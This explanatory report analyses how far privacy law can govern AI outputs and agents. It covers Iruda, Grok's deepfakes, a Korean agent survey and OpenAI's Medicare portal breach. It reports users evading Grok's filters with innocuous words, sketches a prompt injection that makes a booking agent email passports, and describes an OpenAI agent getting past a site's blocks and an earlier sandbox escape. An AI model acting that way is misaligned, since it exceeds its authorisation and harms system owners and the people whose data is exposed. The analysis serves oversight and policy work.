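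Kakao Pay would still have broken Korean law, because the exemption covers only projects that the commission has approved, and Kakao Pay never applied. An application would probably have failed, since a score showing Apple which customers might be short of money has little social benefit. The exemption would not cover DeepSeek's main faults, which concerned prompts sent abroad while the service was running. World would still need consent to scan eyes, because Korea's exemption applies only to data that a company has already lawfully collected, and Japan's exemption for collecting sensitive data applies only if the data is already public.

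The exemption would weaken the PPC's 2023 warning to OpenAI the most, because it allows a developer to collect published sensitive data without consent if the model qualifies. OpenAI would instead have to publish a notice, use the data only for development and delete it when it was no longer needed. The PPC would lose the rule it relied on, though it used that rule against OpenAI only once, and would gain several others that it has never enforced.

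The objection is therefore much stronger for Japan than for Korea, where the commission replaces a rule it could enforce afterwards with one it can enforce in advance. It is strongest for the people whose data is used, who lose the chance to refuse. Suppose a Korean bank gets approval to train a fraud detector on recordings of customers' calls. The exemption means the bank does not have to notify each customer. A customer can find out from the bank's privacy policy or the commission's website, if she thinks to look.

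## Can a privacy authority act on what a model says or generates?

The PIPC ran into the limits of privacy law in its first case against an AI company, five years before the National Assembly gave it a say over AI training. Users had complained about what a chatbot said, but the commission penalised the company for how it had obtained and handled people's messages.

### Iruda

Scatter Lab, a Seoul startup, released a chatbot called Iruda (also written Lee Luda) on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020. It played a 20-year-old female student, and more than 750,000 people used it within three weeks. Many complained about its remarks on sexual minorities and disabled people. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* (2021) describes its language as vulgar, racist, homophobic and ableist. Some people alleged that men had steered the chatbot into sexual conversations, and others said their real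 names and addresses had appeared in its answers, according to Daum News' *Civic groups file petition over human rights violations by chatbot Luda*. Scatter Lab suspended the service in January 2021.

The PIPC began investigating on 12 January 2021 and decided the case on 28 April. Scatter Lab's two older apps, Text At and Science of Love, analysed people's conversations on the messaging service KakaoTalk. The company trained Iruda on about 9.4 billion sentences from some 600,000 users of these apps, without removing names, phone numbers or addresses. It also built a database of about 100 million sentences written by women in their twenties, from which Iruda picked its replies.

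The commission found eight violations. According to Jo (2021), in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*, they included the following:

- Scatter Lab used the conversations for a purpose that people had not agreed to. The apps' privacy policies mentioned "new service development", and the company treated logging in as consent. The commission held that nobody could have foreseen from those words that a chatbot would use their private messages.
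- It handled information about people's sex lives without the separate consent that Korean law requires.
- It collected data on children under 14 without a parent's consent. Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021) puts the number at about 200,000, including 39,000 through Iruda itself.
- It kept the data of people who had closed their accounts.
- It posted AI models on the code-sharing site GitHub together with 1,431 KakaoTalk sentences, which contained 22 first names and 34 place names.

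Scatter Lab received corrective orders and had to pay 103.3 million won ($92,900), made up of a surcharge of 55.5 million and fines of 47.8 million. That is about 170 won for each person whose conversations it used, close to what Kakao Pay later paid per person.

None of the violations concerned anything Iruda said. If Scatter Lab had explained its plans, obtained proper consent and removed every identifier, the chatbot could have insulted the same groups without breaking the privacy act. In *Case Study of the AI Chatting Service's Violation of the PIPA* (Park, 2021), a Korean lawyer stressed how hard it is to find and remove all the personal data in free text. Removing it all would still have left the slurs in, because a slur against a group doesn't identify anyone.

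The decision did bear on the remarks indirectly. Iruda replied with sentences that real women had typed, so a developer barred from using those messages would have needed another source of replies. Regulators cannot control the output of today's chatbots as directly, because these chatbots compose new sentences.

The complaint about hate speech went to the National Human Rights Commission of Korea. On 3 February 2021 a group of civic organisations petitioned it to recommend audits of AI systems, an equality law covering discrimination by AI, and a right to refuse automated decisions (Lee, in *Preventing the Abuse of Artificial Intelligence Technology*). The commission dismissed the complaint, saying it could not investigate the chatbot's hate speech because Iruda "is not a person" (Lee, in *Human Rights Commission "Cannot Investigate Hate Speech as It Is Not a Person"*). This reasoning is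 strange, since people had built the chatbot and put it on Facebook. The commission later wrote guidelines on AI and human rights and recommended them to the government (Cho, in *Human Rights Commission Establishes AI Human Rights Guidelines*). South Korea now has a limited right to refuse automated decisions, but neither the human rights commission nor the privacy commission ruled on the remarks.

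### Grok in January 2026

Five years later, a chatbot harmed people who could be identified. On 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI added a button to the social network X that let users edit images there with its chatbot Grok, including other people's photographs. Users soon found that innocent-looking words such as "paint" or "floss" got past the filters, and they used Grok to make sexual deepfakes of real people. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including about 23,000 of children. The press reported a total of 1.8 million.

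The Korea Times' *Korea moves to investigate Grok over sexually exploitative deepfake images* (2026) shows how differently two Korean regulators responded. On 14 January the Korea Media and Communications Commission told X to reply within two weeks with a plan for preventing Grok from generating illegal or harmful content and for limiting minors' access to such content. The regulator already supervised X under youth protection rules, which require the company to have a youth protection officer and report every year, so it did not need to establish whether the matter was within its remit.

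The PIPC reportedly started a preliminary review later that month to establish whether a violation had occurred and whether it had jurisdiction. It planned to study xAI's explanation and what regulators abroad were doing. In Korea, turning someone's picture into a sexual image without consent may count as unlawful handling of personal data, but the commission had never tested this in a case involving an image generator. No result had become public by early December 2026.

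Communications authorities in Indonesia and Malaysia moved to block access to Grok, as did the Philippines. Blocking a chatbot does not require a legal argument about personal data, but it also cuts off everyone who uses it for harmless purposes.

| Date in 2026 | Body | Step |
|---|---|---|
| January | Communications authorities in Indonesia and Malaysia; the Philippine government | Moved to block Grok |
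| 14 January | Korea Media and Communications Commission | Demanded a plan to prevent harmful content |
| January | PIPC, South Korea | Began a preliminary review, including of its own jurisdiction |
| January | PCPD, Hong Kong | Contacted the company and advised users |
| 15 January | Privacy Commissioner of Canada | Opened cases against X and xAI |
| 3 February | Information Commissioner's Office, UK | Opened formal investigations of X and xAI |
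| 17 February | Data Protection Commission, Ireland | Announced an inquiry into X |
| 23 February | 61 privacy authorities | Issued a joint statement |
| 11 June | Privacy Commissioner of Canada | Found that X and xAI had broken the law |

The European regulators doubted their powers less than the PIPC did. ICO (2026) said the reports raised serious concerns under data protection law, and the British office is examining Grok's "potential to produce" harmful sexual content as well as the images people had made. Data Protection Commission (2026) likewise treats the images themselves as involving personal data. Both announcements opened investigations and reached no conclusions.

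xAI's main repairs came before any of these three privacy cases began. It blocked sexualised images of real people on the @Grok account on 8 January and in its other versions of Grok on 14 January. Governments' threats to block the service and the bad publicity probably did more to bring this about than privacy law.

### The joint statement

EDPS's *Joint Statement on AI-Generated Imagery and the Protection of Privacy* (2026) came from the enforcement working group of the Global Privacy Assembly, to which the PIPC belongs. The 61 signers included the authorities of South Korea, Singapore, Hong Kong and the Philippines. Japan's PPC, the Thai PDPC and the Chinese and Vietnamese ministries did not sign.

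The signers set out four expectations for organisations that develop or use AI to generate content:

- build in strong safeguards against the misuse of personal information and against intimate images made without consent, above all of children
- be open about what a system can do, what its safeguards are, which uses the organisation accepts and what happens to people who misuse it
- give people an easy way to have harmful content about them removed, and act quickly
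- add protections for children, and explain the risks to children, parents and teachers in suitable language

These are unusual requests for privacy officials. The first asks developers to control what a model produces, an issue the PIPC did not address in the Iruda decision. The signers also mentioned "defamatory depictions" as well as sexual images. But they are concerned with content about real individuals, which leaves out a racist joke or a recipe for explosives.

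The statement is not binding and does not name Grok or X. It acknowledges that legal requirements vary between countries, and the signers committed only to sharing information about their approaches where their laws allow. In Asia Economy's *International Data Protection Authorities Join Forces on Grok-Driven Deepfake Concerns* (2026), the PIPC said the statement mattered because the international community had spoken with a consistent voice. The statement is good evidence that these authorities consider deepfakes within their remit, but it shows much less about whether their courts would agree.

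### How Canada reached Grok's images

Canada's privacy commissioner had to answer this question under the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), which covers companies that collect, use or disclose personal information in the course of business and contains no rules on AI. The reasoning in the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) had several stages, and the case could have ended at any of them.

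The commissioner's office held that the act applied to X and xAI, which are American companies, because they had millions of Canadian users, earned money from some of them and moved data across the border. An online service does not need an office in Canada to fall under Canadian law.

The office then held that a deepfake is the victim's personal information even though it is false. PIPEDA defines personal information as information about an identifiable individual. The body in the image isn't the victim's, but the office found that the image qualifies because it appears to be about her.

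The office then considered consent. Canadian law requires express consent when information is sensitive, when people would not expect the use, or when there is a real risk of significant harm, and the office found that all three conditions applied. Someone who posts a holiday photo for friends does not expect a stranger to turn it into pornography. X and xAI admitted that they had no process for asking the people depicted for consent.

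Their main defence was that they did not need one, because the user chose the photo and typed the instruction, and so collected and used the information, for "personal" or "artistic" purposes that the act does not cover. A company that sells photo-editing software to run on customers' own computers could reasonably make this argument, since it never receives the picture. But xAI received the photos and ran the model, and the @Grok account posted its results in public threads by default. The office held both companies accountable because they had built, deployed and hosted the tool as a business.

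The office could have based its decision on the missing consent alone, but it also applied PIPEDA's rule that a company may use personal information only for purposes a reasonable person would consider appropriate in the circumstances. It weighed the sensitivity of the information, whether the companies had a legitimate need, whether they could have met it in a less intrusive way, and whether the benefit justified the loss of privacy. It accepted that the companies had a genuine business interest in offering an image generator, but not in offering one that allows sexual deepfakes without consent. They could have launched the product with stronger safeguards at comparable cost.

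In this last stage, the office moved into ordinary safety work and read the companies' risk assessments. It found that X had assessed an earlier image model but did not add the new one until March 2026, after the scandal. In its own assessment, xAI mentioned sexual exploitation, rated the occasional deepfake a "low" risk and did not consider that large numbers of users might make them. xAI also had not assessed the @Grok account separately, although the account's images went straight to the public. The companies introduced the technical blocks more than ten days after starting their crisis procedure.

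The office worked from the companies' written answers and public reports, and it describes no tests of its own on Grok. X reported that "unwanted sexual content violations" had fallen by about half, but did not give the starting number. xAI said it had no reliable way to count harmful images made with its separate app. The office therefore put the burden of proof on the companies, which a regulator without engineers could also do, and held the case unresolved because they had not shown that their safeguards worked.

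### What the Canadian finding cannot do

The commissioner recommended that X and xAI suspend the image tool on all their products until they could demonstrate adequate safeguards. The companies refused but agreed to other measures, including a yearly outside audit, regular checks for deepfakes that get past the safeguards, and quarterly reports with statistics. Commissioner Philippe Dufresne said that the office lacks the ability to enforce the law effectively, according to IAPP's *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law* (2026).

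If any realistic image that appears to be about a person is her personal information, then so is a satirical deepfake of a prime minister, which people also make without asking for consent. A regulator that applied this principle to every deepfake would soon have to decide what counts as satire. The office avoided this problem by confining the case to sexual deepfakes, where sensitivity and harm are greatest.

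The lawyer Jasmine Samra thinks the finding means, more broadly, that organisations building or using generative AI may remain accountable when their systems enable foreseeable misuse of personal information. Foreseeability is a demanding standard for developers, because people have found some harmful use for almost every general-purpose model.

### The same argument in Singapore, Seoul and Tokyo

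Singapore's statute comes closest to Canada's. Both limit organisations to purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate, but Singapore's PDPC can issue binding directions and impose financial penalties, which the Canadian office cannot. The companies' argument that the user is responsible would probably be no more successful in Singapore, because the PDPC's guidelines hold the business that deploys a chatbot primarily responsible for it. The PDPC signed the joint statement in February but is not known to have brought a case over Grok.

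The PIPC could also follow most of the Canadian steps. Pictures are personal data under Korean law, and the Iruda decision had already applied the separate consent rule to information about people's sex lives. The commission would still have to show that a fabricated scene counts as information about the victim, and that xAI, rather than the user, was handling it. If it succeeded, it could issue a corrective order that X could not simply decline. It is unclear why the commission has been silent. xAI's January repairs may have made the case less urgent, and a commission with 31 investigators cannot pursue every case.

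Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission (PPC) would need a different legal basis. Japan's list of sensitive data includes medical history and criminal records but not sex life, so the strict consent rule for such data does not cover a sexual deepfake as such. However, the privacy act bans using personal data in ways that may encourage unlawful or unjust acts. The ban suits brokers who supply fraudsters with lists of people, but it is unclear whether it covers a company whose customers misuse its image tool. The PPC would also have to depart from its habit of giving guidance first.

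### Outputs a privacy law reaches, and outputs it does not

The cases suggest a rough test: does the harm come through information about a living person whom someone could identify?

| Output or service | Within reach? | Legal ground | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual image of a real person | Yes, on the Canadian reasoning | Consent, appropriate purpose, sensitive data | Untested in Asia; the company may blame the user |
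| False statement about a named person | Mostly | Accuracy, correction | An invented claim has no record to correct |
| Training data that a model repeats | Yes | Security, unlawful disclosure | Someone has to extract it first |
| Guess about a person's health, beliefs or sexuality | Partly | Sensitive data | It stays hidden in a private chat |
| Service open to young children | Yes, for access | Parental consent | Leaves the answers to adults alone |
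| Hate speech that names no one | No | None | No identifiable victim |
| Instructions for a weapon or cyberattack | No | None | The answer is about no one |
| Manipulation of the user | Rarely | Fairness, purpose limits | Hard to separate from persuasion |

In May 2026, Canada's federal and provincial commissioners also concluded that OpenAI had broken privacy law when it launched ChatGPT, by scraping personal information without consent and generating inaccurate outputs (iPhone in Canada's *Canada Rules X Broke Privacy Law Over AI Images* (2026)). The federal office considers the matter conditionally resolved because OpenAI has made commitments. Together with the Grok finding, this helps the pharmacist whom a chatbot calls a thief, because the claim would be her personal information even though it is untrue and no record of it exists. She would still have to find out what the chatbot says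 about her.

The Iruda case is the nearest Asian precedent for a model that repeats its training data. The PIPC treated the sentences posted on GitHub as a violation, although the only personal details it listed were first names and rough locations, because those details could help identify someone. It would presumably treat a chatbot that repeats a private conversation to strangers at least as severely.

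A model's guesses about a person are harder for an authority to act on. If a manager pastes a colleague's emails into a chatbot and asks whether the colleague is pregnant, the answer is very private information about her, whether or not it is right. Vietnam's decree expressly protects inferences that help identify a person, but authorities elsewhere would have to apply their general definition of personal data. An authority would also have to learn of the conversation, which only the manager and the provider can see.

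The rule on children controls who may use the service, so the PIPC could have made Scatter Lab exclude children under 14 even if Iruda had said nothing offensive. This protects younger children from bad answers without requiring officials to judge those answers, but it does not protect a 15-year-old. DeepSeek introduced age checks during an inspection that focused on data transfers and privacy notices and did not examine its answers.

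The limits of the test can look arbitrary. A sexual image of a real child is personal data, but an equally realistic image of an invented child is not, so only criminal or online-safety law can deal with it. Korea's privacy law covers only living people, so it does not reach a deepfake of a dead actress. If Iruda had insulted one disabled user by name, that user might have had a complaint about their personal data, but the many more people it insulted as a group had none.

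Dangerous instructions are the clearest case of output that falls outside data protection law. When a user asks how to make a nerve agent, the question may be personal data because it comes from an account, but the answer would be just as dangerous if the user were anonymous. Privacy duties can even make such requests harder to catch, because a company has to read and keep what people type to detect them, while data minimisation pushes it to keep less. The Canadian commissioner tried to reconcile monitoring with privacy by asking X and xAI to monitor for deepfakes "in a privacy protective manner".

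### Could fairness duties cover the rest?

Some privacy duties are vague enough that regulators could apply them more widely than they have. These include Canada's appropriateness test, the duty in many laws to handle data fairly, and Japan's ban on improper use. Under Article 1, in the text published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute, Korea's act aims to protect individual freedom and rights and to realise individual dignity and value, and Iruda's remarks were plainly an affront to people's dignity.

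A supporter of a broader reading would argue that whenever a chatbot replies to someone with an account, the company is handling her personal data, because it uses what she typed and often what it remembers about her. The law requires the company to handle that data fairly. On this view, a reply that deceives or endangers her is unfair, so the authority may act on it. The supporter would add that people need this protection now, and that an authority that waits for parliament may wait years while millions of people use the product.

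An unfair reply does not always involve unfair handling of personal data. It does when a companion chatbot learns from a user's messages that she is recently widowed, then brings up her husband whenever she tries to log off. She shared this to be comforted, and nobody would think it appropriate for the company to use it to lengthen her sessions, so a privacy authority has a good case for stepping in. Hate speech and weapon instructions are different because the same words would do the same harm if the company knew nothing about the reader. A broad reading of privacy law therefore covers some manipulation but not hate speech or weapon instructions.

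The usual reply is that a company must be able to tell in advance what the law forbids. This is a serious concern in Korea, where surcharges can reach 10% of total revenue. If "fair" handling meant that every answer had to be decent and safe, the privacy act would become a general law on AI speech, and commissioners chosen for other work would decide which answers were acceptable. A court would probably reject that reading, and the loss could also weaken the authority's position in cases it ought to win.

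Legislatures can write rules on outputs when they want them. Vietnam's privacy law has an article on harmful AI, and China's internet regulator tests chatbots' answers under separate rules. This suggests that ordinary data protection duties do not already include such rules.

The reply is less convincing against a regulator that gives notice first. An authority could publish its interpretation, consult on it and apply it only to later conduct, as Singapore has done with its AI guidelines. Fairness duties are also no vaguer than the duty of care that courts apply to manufacturers. But an authority cannot gain a power that the statute lacks by giving notice. The PIPC felt obliged to check its jurisdiction even over sexual images of real people, which are the easiest outputs to connect with personal data. Its legal basis for acting against a chatbot that insulted a minority would be much weaker.

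Virginia and Oregon took a different route against Grok in November 2026, suing SpaceX, which now owns xAI, under consumer-protection law. They alleged that the company had avoided safeguards when designing and releasing the chatbot (송 (2026), in *버지니아·오리건, 스페이스X 상대 첫 소송…그록 '스파이시 모드' 안전장치 회피 주장*). New Mexico followed on 1 December with a suit that seeks $5,000 per violation and the surrender of profits (송 (2026), in *뉴멕시코주, 83쪽 소장으로 머스크·xAI 제소…그록 성적 이미지 책임 묻는다*). Like the Canadian case, New Mexico's complaint is about images of real children and adults, but a consumer claim about an unsafe product does not depend on whether the people pictured are real.

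## Can privacy rules restrain AI agents?

A chatbot can answer most questions from what its user types, but an AI agent that carries out tasks needs access to the user's accounts, messages and files. Privacy rules are therefore most likely to double as safety rules when they apply to agents. If the company running an agent gives it only the data each task needs, as data minimisation requires, the agent can't leak or misuse the rest, even if it malfunctions or an attacker takes control of it. Security engineers follow a similar rule, called least privilege, which limits a program to the access its job requires.

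Limiting the personal data an agent can see does not always limit the damage it can do. With a payment token, a code that stands in for a card number, an agent can spend a customer's money while knowing almost nothing about her.

### Booking a trip

A woman in Seoul asks an agent to book a weekend in Fukuoka for herself and her mother. The agent asks for access to her email, calendar and payment card. It needs their passport details and the date of a free weekend, but her mailbox also holds her medical results and messages from friends who never agreed to share them with the agent. Under the data minimisation duty, the company should restrict the agent to travel bookings or ask her to paste in the details.

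Suppose an AI agent planning a trip learns that the user's mother uses a wheelchair and saves this for future trips. This is health data about someone who has never used the service, so in Korea the company would generally need the mother's separate consent. The company may use the information to choose a hotel but not to sell insurance, and must delete it when it is no longer needed.

The agent then sends the passport details to an airline and a hotel in Japan, so the rules on third parties and transfers abroad apply. In a prompt injection attack, hidden text on the hotel's web page might instruct any agent that reads it to email the guests' documents to a stranger. If the agent obeys, the company may have failed to keep the data secure and may have to report a breach. If the hidden text makes the agent cancel the return flight instead, the weakness is the same but no data has leaked. A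 privacy authority would have to argue that the altered booking is itself damage to personal data.

Finally, the agent buys non-refundable tickets for the wrong weekend. It used the right card for the purpose she gave and sent the details only to the airline, so the company has probably not broken privacy law. Whether she gets her money back depends on contract, consumer and payment law. Korea's right over automated decisions would not help her, because it covers decisions an organisation makes about a person, and the agent was shopping on her behalf.

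| Step | Does privacy law govern it? | Main rules | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Yes | Minimisation, security | Power to act that needs little data, such as paying |
| Memory | Yes | Purpose limitation, sensitive data, deletion | Whether the agent chooses well with what it remembers |
| Outside tools | Mostly | Security, third parties, transfers abroad | Hijacked actions that expose no data |
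| Mistaken payment | Rarely | Accuracy, if wrong personal data caused the mistake | The refund, and who is to blame |

The table covers cases where a company receives the data. If the woman runs an open-weight model on her own laptop, she is handling the data for her own purposes, and an authority may have no company to give orders to. X and xAI lost a similar argument in Canada largely because they hosted the image tool themselves.

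### What fifteen organisations told researchers in Korea

The PIPC has been collecting evidence on how companies handle these steps. On 23 September 2026, Kim Byoung-pil, a professor at the Korean university KAIST, presented a survey to a council of officials, academics, lawyers, companies and civic groups that advises the commission on AI and privacy. Over about six weeks from July, the researchers interviewed 15 Korean and foreign organisations that develop or use AI. The organisations were using agents to develop software, search internal documents and support customers, according to 최 (2026), in *AI가 '알아서' 일하는 에이전틱 AI 시대⋯"정보 승인·책임 기준 세워야*.

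They generally let agents work alone until an action could do real harm. A person gives final approval for four kinds of action:

- transactions and payments
- changes to personal data
- sending data outside the organisation
- changes to access permissions

Two of the four items on the list concern personal data. The other two, payments and permissions, are there because mistakes with them are damaging, whether or not anyone's privacy suffers. For good reasons of their own, companies have therefore adopted a wider safeguard than privacy law would require.

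The organisations also restricted agents' permissions, used two-step authentication, ran agents in sandboxes (closed environments cut off from other systems) and reviewed security before launch. Some had a separate system, rather than the model, decide whether an agent could open personal data or send it out. This matters because prompt injection changes what the model decides to do. A hidden instruction may lead the model to try to email someone's passport to an unknown address, but a fixed rule against sending attachments to such addresses would still block it. The organisations named prompt injection and excessive permissions among the main risks, 방 reported.

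The researchers also asked where the organisations were unsure how the law applies. Each could give several answers.

| Legal uncertainty | Organisations naming it, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| The legal status of each party and who is responsible | 8 |
| How much of a user's authority she can hand to an AI system | 7 |
| What purposes cover information that the AI generates or combines | 6 |
| How long to keep conversation records and long-term memory, and when to delete them | 6 |

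The survey covered so few organisations that the gap between eight and six means little. Press accounts of it also omit how many organisations require human approval for each action, and nobody checked whether the people approving read what they approve. The answers are still useful because they show what puzzles companies that already run agents.

The Kakao Pay case was decided on whether Alipay was legally a contractor or a third party. The same question arises each time an AI agent calls an outside service. The agent may choose the service itself, seconds before sending anything, so the user and the company may not know in advance who will receive which data.

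### The planned Korean guide

The commission intends to answer some of these questions in a guide to personal data processing by agentic AI (a provisional title). In September it said it would publish the guide by the end of 2026, and it had apparently not done so by early December. It planned to take the survey and the council's discussion into account.

Kim urged the commission to do more than warn about risks and to specify in its guide which tasks an agent may complete without approval, how long companies may keep logs and memory, and how developers, service operators and tool suppliers share responsibility. Kim also wanted the rules to vary with an agent's autonomy and risk. These requests are in tension, because a risk-based rule leaves a company to work out whether, for example, its agent may rebook a train but not a flight.

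If the guide follows Kim's advice, the commission will advise companies on how much an agent may do by itself, which is as much a safety question as a privacy one. The guide would presumably be non-binding, like the commission's earlier AI guides. But the commission would have a published standard for judging a company whose agent leaked data, just as it judged DeepSeek against its 2024 protection measures.

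### Advice from elsewhere in the region

In July 2026, the regulators of Singapore, Hong Kong, Thailand and the Philippines advised companies not to default to consent, partly because increasingly autonomous systems complicate consent. They proposed risk-based governance, accountability and transparency as a workable foundation, Galvez reported.

The trip supports their argument. When the woman clicks "agree", nobody knows which websites the agent will visit, and nobody asks her friends and mother for consent. If the agent asked again at every step, she would save no time over booking the trip herself, and she would soon stop reading the requests. Under a risk-based approach, the company must identify what could go wrong and limit the agent accordingly, which also makes the agent safer.

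Relying less on consent would deprive authorities of a rule that is easy to enforce. The orders against Kakao Pay and World were based largely on missing or invalid consent. An authority can check whether a company asked for consent much more easily than whether an agent's limits were reasonable, which takes engineers to assess.

Singapore has gone furthest in describing such limits. In January 2026 the IMDA, the agency that houses the Singapore PDPC, published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It is voluntary and advises organisations to take four steps:

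1. Assess the risks beforehand and limit the agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data.
2. Keep people accountable, with checkpoints where a person has to approve what the agent does.
3. Use technical controls throughout the agent's life, such as testing it and restricting it to approved services.
4. Tell users what the agent can do and train them to use it responsibly.

Almost all of the IMDA's framework also applies to agents that handle no personal data, such as one that orders parts for a factory. The IMDA could write it that broadly because the framework is advice from a technology agency and doesn't interpret the privacy act. For the same reason, Singapore's PDPC could not penalise a company merely for ignoring the framework. The PDPC would have to show that the company had breached a duty under the act, for instance by failing to protect customers' data.

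Hong Kong's March guidance on agents and Thailand's draft AI guidelines are also non-binding. None of these authorities is known to have brought a case over something an agent did.

### The Medicare portal breach

The closest real test comes from Australia. In June 2026 OpenAI's research team asked an agent running on an internal model to research public spending on medicines. The model ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance.

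In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), Anthony Albanese said that the website repeatedly blocked the agent's requests and that the agent found a way around the blocks. Without a password, the agent made the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records, personal information or login details. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said that the data consisted of aggregated medical statistics, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026).

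OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed an address where Services Australia, which runs the website, receives security tips from the public. Staff noticed the email the next day, so the government learned of the breach 12 weeks after it happened and about four weeks after OpenAI had documented it.

Australia's privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, enforces a law on personal information, and on the evidence so far the agent took none. Statistics can be personal information if a group is so small that its members could be identified, but nobody has suggested that this happened here. Albanese's taskforce included the prime minister's department, the national cybersecurity coordinator, the signals intelligence agency, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia,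 but not the privacy regulator.

If the agent had opened patient records, the regulator could have investigated the following:

- **Security.** It could have asked whether Services Australia had taken reasonable steps to protect the records.
- **Collection.** It could have asked whether OpenAI had obtained the records by lawful and fair means, which would have been hard for the company to argue.
- **Notification.** Australian organisations must tell the regulator and the people affected about a breach likely to cause serious harm, and have 30 days to assess a suspected one.

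The notification duty fits this case badly. It falls on the organisation that holds the data, in this case Services Australia, which did not know about the breach. The law is based on the assumption that the intruder is a criminal who would never report a break-in. Here the intruder belonged to a company that had a security team and knew what had happened, but the duty was not written to make such a company tell its victim.

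Even with patient records involved, the regulator would have had little basis for asking why the agent kept going after the website blocked it. The answer depends on how OpenAI trained the model, which safeguards OpenAI had removed and what the agent was trying to achieve. The regulator could have demanded documents about the records and perhaps learned some of this in the process. But its findings would have been about how OpenAI handled information, and it could not have required tests of whether other models would also keep going after being blocked.

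That question matters because the Australian incident was not the only case. White reports in *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach* that an OpenAI agent had earlier escaped its testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's spokesperson said of the Australian incident that "our models took actions we did not intend".

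Privacy Commissioner Carly Kind said that AI companies calling for regulation "don't know the extent to which they are regulated already" and had largely ignored how existing cybersecurity frameworks apply (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). This is a fair criticism of a company whose agents read customers' mail, but it does not give the privacy regulator a case when an agent breaks into a server that holds statistics.

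The Australian government has concluded that it needs new rules. On 10 November it announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report cyber incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It also accepted a recommendation to consider deadlines for reporting misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct that an AI system's makers did not intend. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the review did not create this duty or set a start date.

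### Limits on access, and records of what agents do

Data minimisation would not have prevented the Medicare breach, because nobody had given the agent access to the non-public files. It got in through a flaw in the server. Permission limits restrain an agent that stays within them, or one that an attacker hijacks, but they are much weaker against an agent that can find a way around them. This will matter more as agents get better at hacking.

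최대선, a professor at Soongsil University in Seoul, told online retailers in October that restricting access and requiring human approval cannot fully control agents. Companies should therefore record what their agents do and check the records continuously. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing such records.

But a full record of an agent's work for the woman in Seoul would contain her emails, her mother's passport number and the note about the wheelchair. Data minimisation conflicts with safety here, as it does in the monitoring of chatbots. The company could remove names and documents from the log and keep only the actions, which would be enough to show that an agent had sent commands to a server it had no reason to contact. The organisations in Kim's survey asked, among other things, how long to keep even this reduced log. OpenAI documented the Medicare breach 54 days after it happened,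 so a rule requiring deletion after 30 days could have destroyed the evidence before anyone looked.

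## Which safety concerns do privacy powers miss, and who covers them?

As far as anyone knows, OpenAI's agent took no personal information from the Australian Medicare server, and a test that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 1 December 2026 involved none. AISI, a research organisation inside a British government department, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with stronger security than its earlier simulations and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into it without human help in every run they completed, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never broke in.

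Some conditions favoured the models. The institute tested them with their cyber safeguards off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra starting access. But until April 2026 no model had completed even the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience.

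The test used an invented company, so the danger involved nobody's personal data. A privacy authority in Seoul or Singapore would have very little legal basis for acting on the report.

### Five limits of privacy law

Privacy law applies only when someone handles personal data. Legislatures wrote it to deal with the misuse of information about people, and without that condition privacy officials could regulate almost any computer program. Defenders of the authorities can argue that the law still covers every developer of large language models, because all such models learn from some personal data. An authority that found the training unlawful might even order the model destroyed, which would eliminate its hacking ability. But the order would depend on how the developer got the data, so a company that trained an equally dangerous model on lawfully obtained text would face no such order.

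If someone used such a model in a real attack and stole customer records, the privacy authority would have a case, but probably against the company that was attacked, because it had a duty to keep the records secure. The model's developer has no duty to those customers under privacy law unless it also handled their data.

The law is also limited to protecting the people in the data, not the public at large. A Korean developer that relies on legitimate interest must weigh that interest against the rights of the people in its training set. That balance leaves out the patients of a hospital that the model might one day help to shut down, because they aren't in the training set. Authorities often act for large groups, as the PIPC did over DeepSeek, and Korea's AI-training exemption requires a public or social benefit. But the conditions the PIPC may attach to the exemption concern people's rights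 in their data and its safe handling, so the commission has little power to address dangers to people outside the dataset.

Most cases begin with a complaint or a leak, and authorities must deal with breach reports, which are rising quickly in Korea. Responding after the event suits leaks, which are usually small and frequent, but works badly for dangerous capabilities because the first incident may be the disaster. This limit is more practical than legal, since Korea's preliminary inspections and Hong Kong's compliance checks both start before anything has gone wrong. But these checks begin with organisations that offer a service or use AI locally. The agent in the Medicare breach ran on an internal model that OpenAI had not released, so inspectors had no product to examine.

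No privacy authority outside China and Vietnam has an express power to test what a model can do. Authorities elsewhere can demand records of how a company handles data, and they can open an account and try the chatbot. To measure a model's hacking ability, they would need a realistic network to attack, engineers to run the test and a version of the model without safeguards, which in practice only the developer can supply. In the Grok case, the Canadian commissioner got around the lack of engineers by making the companies prove that their safeguards worked. That approach works only where the company has a legal duty to meet, which it had in Canada because the images were of real people.

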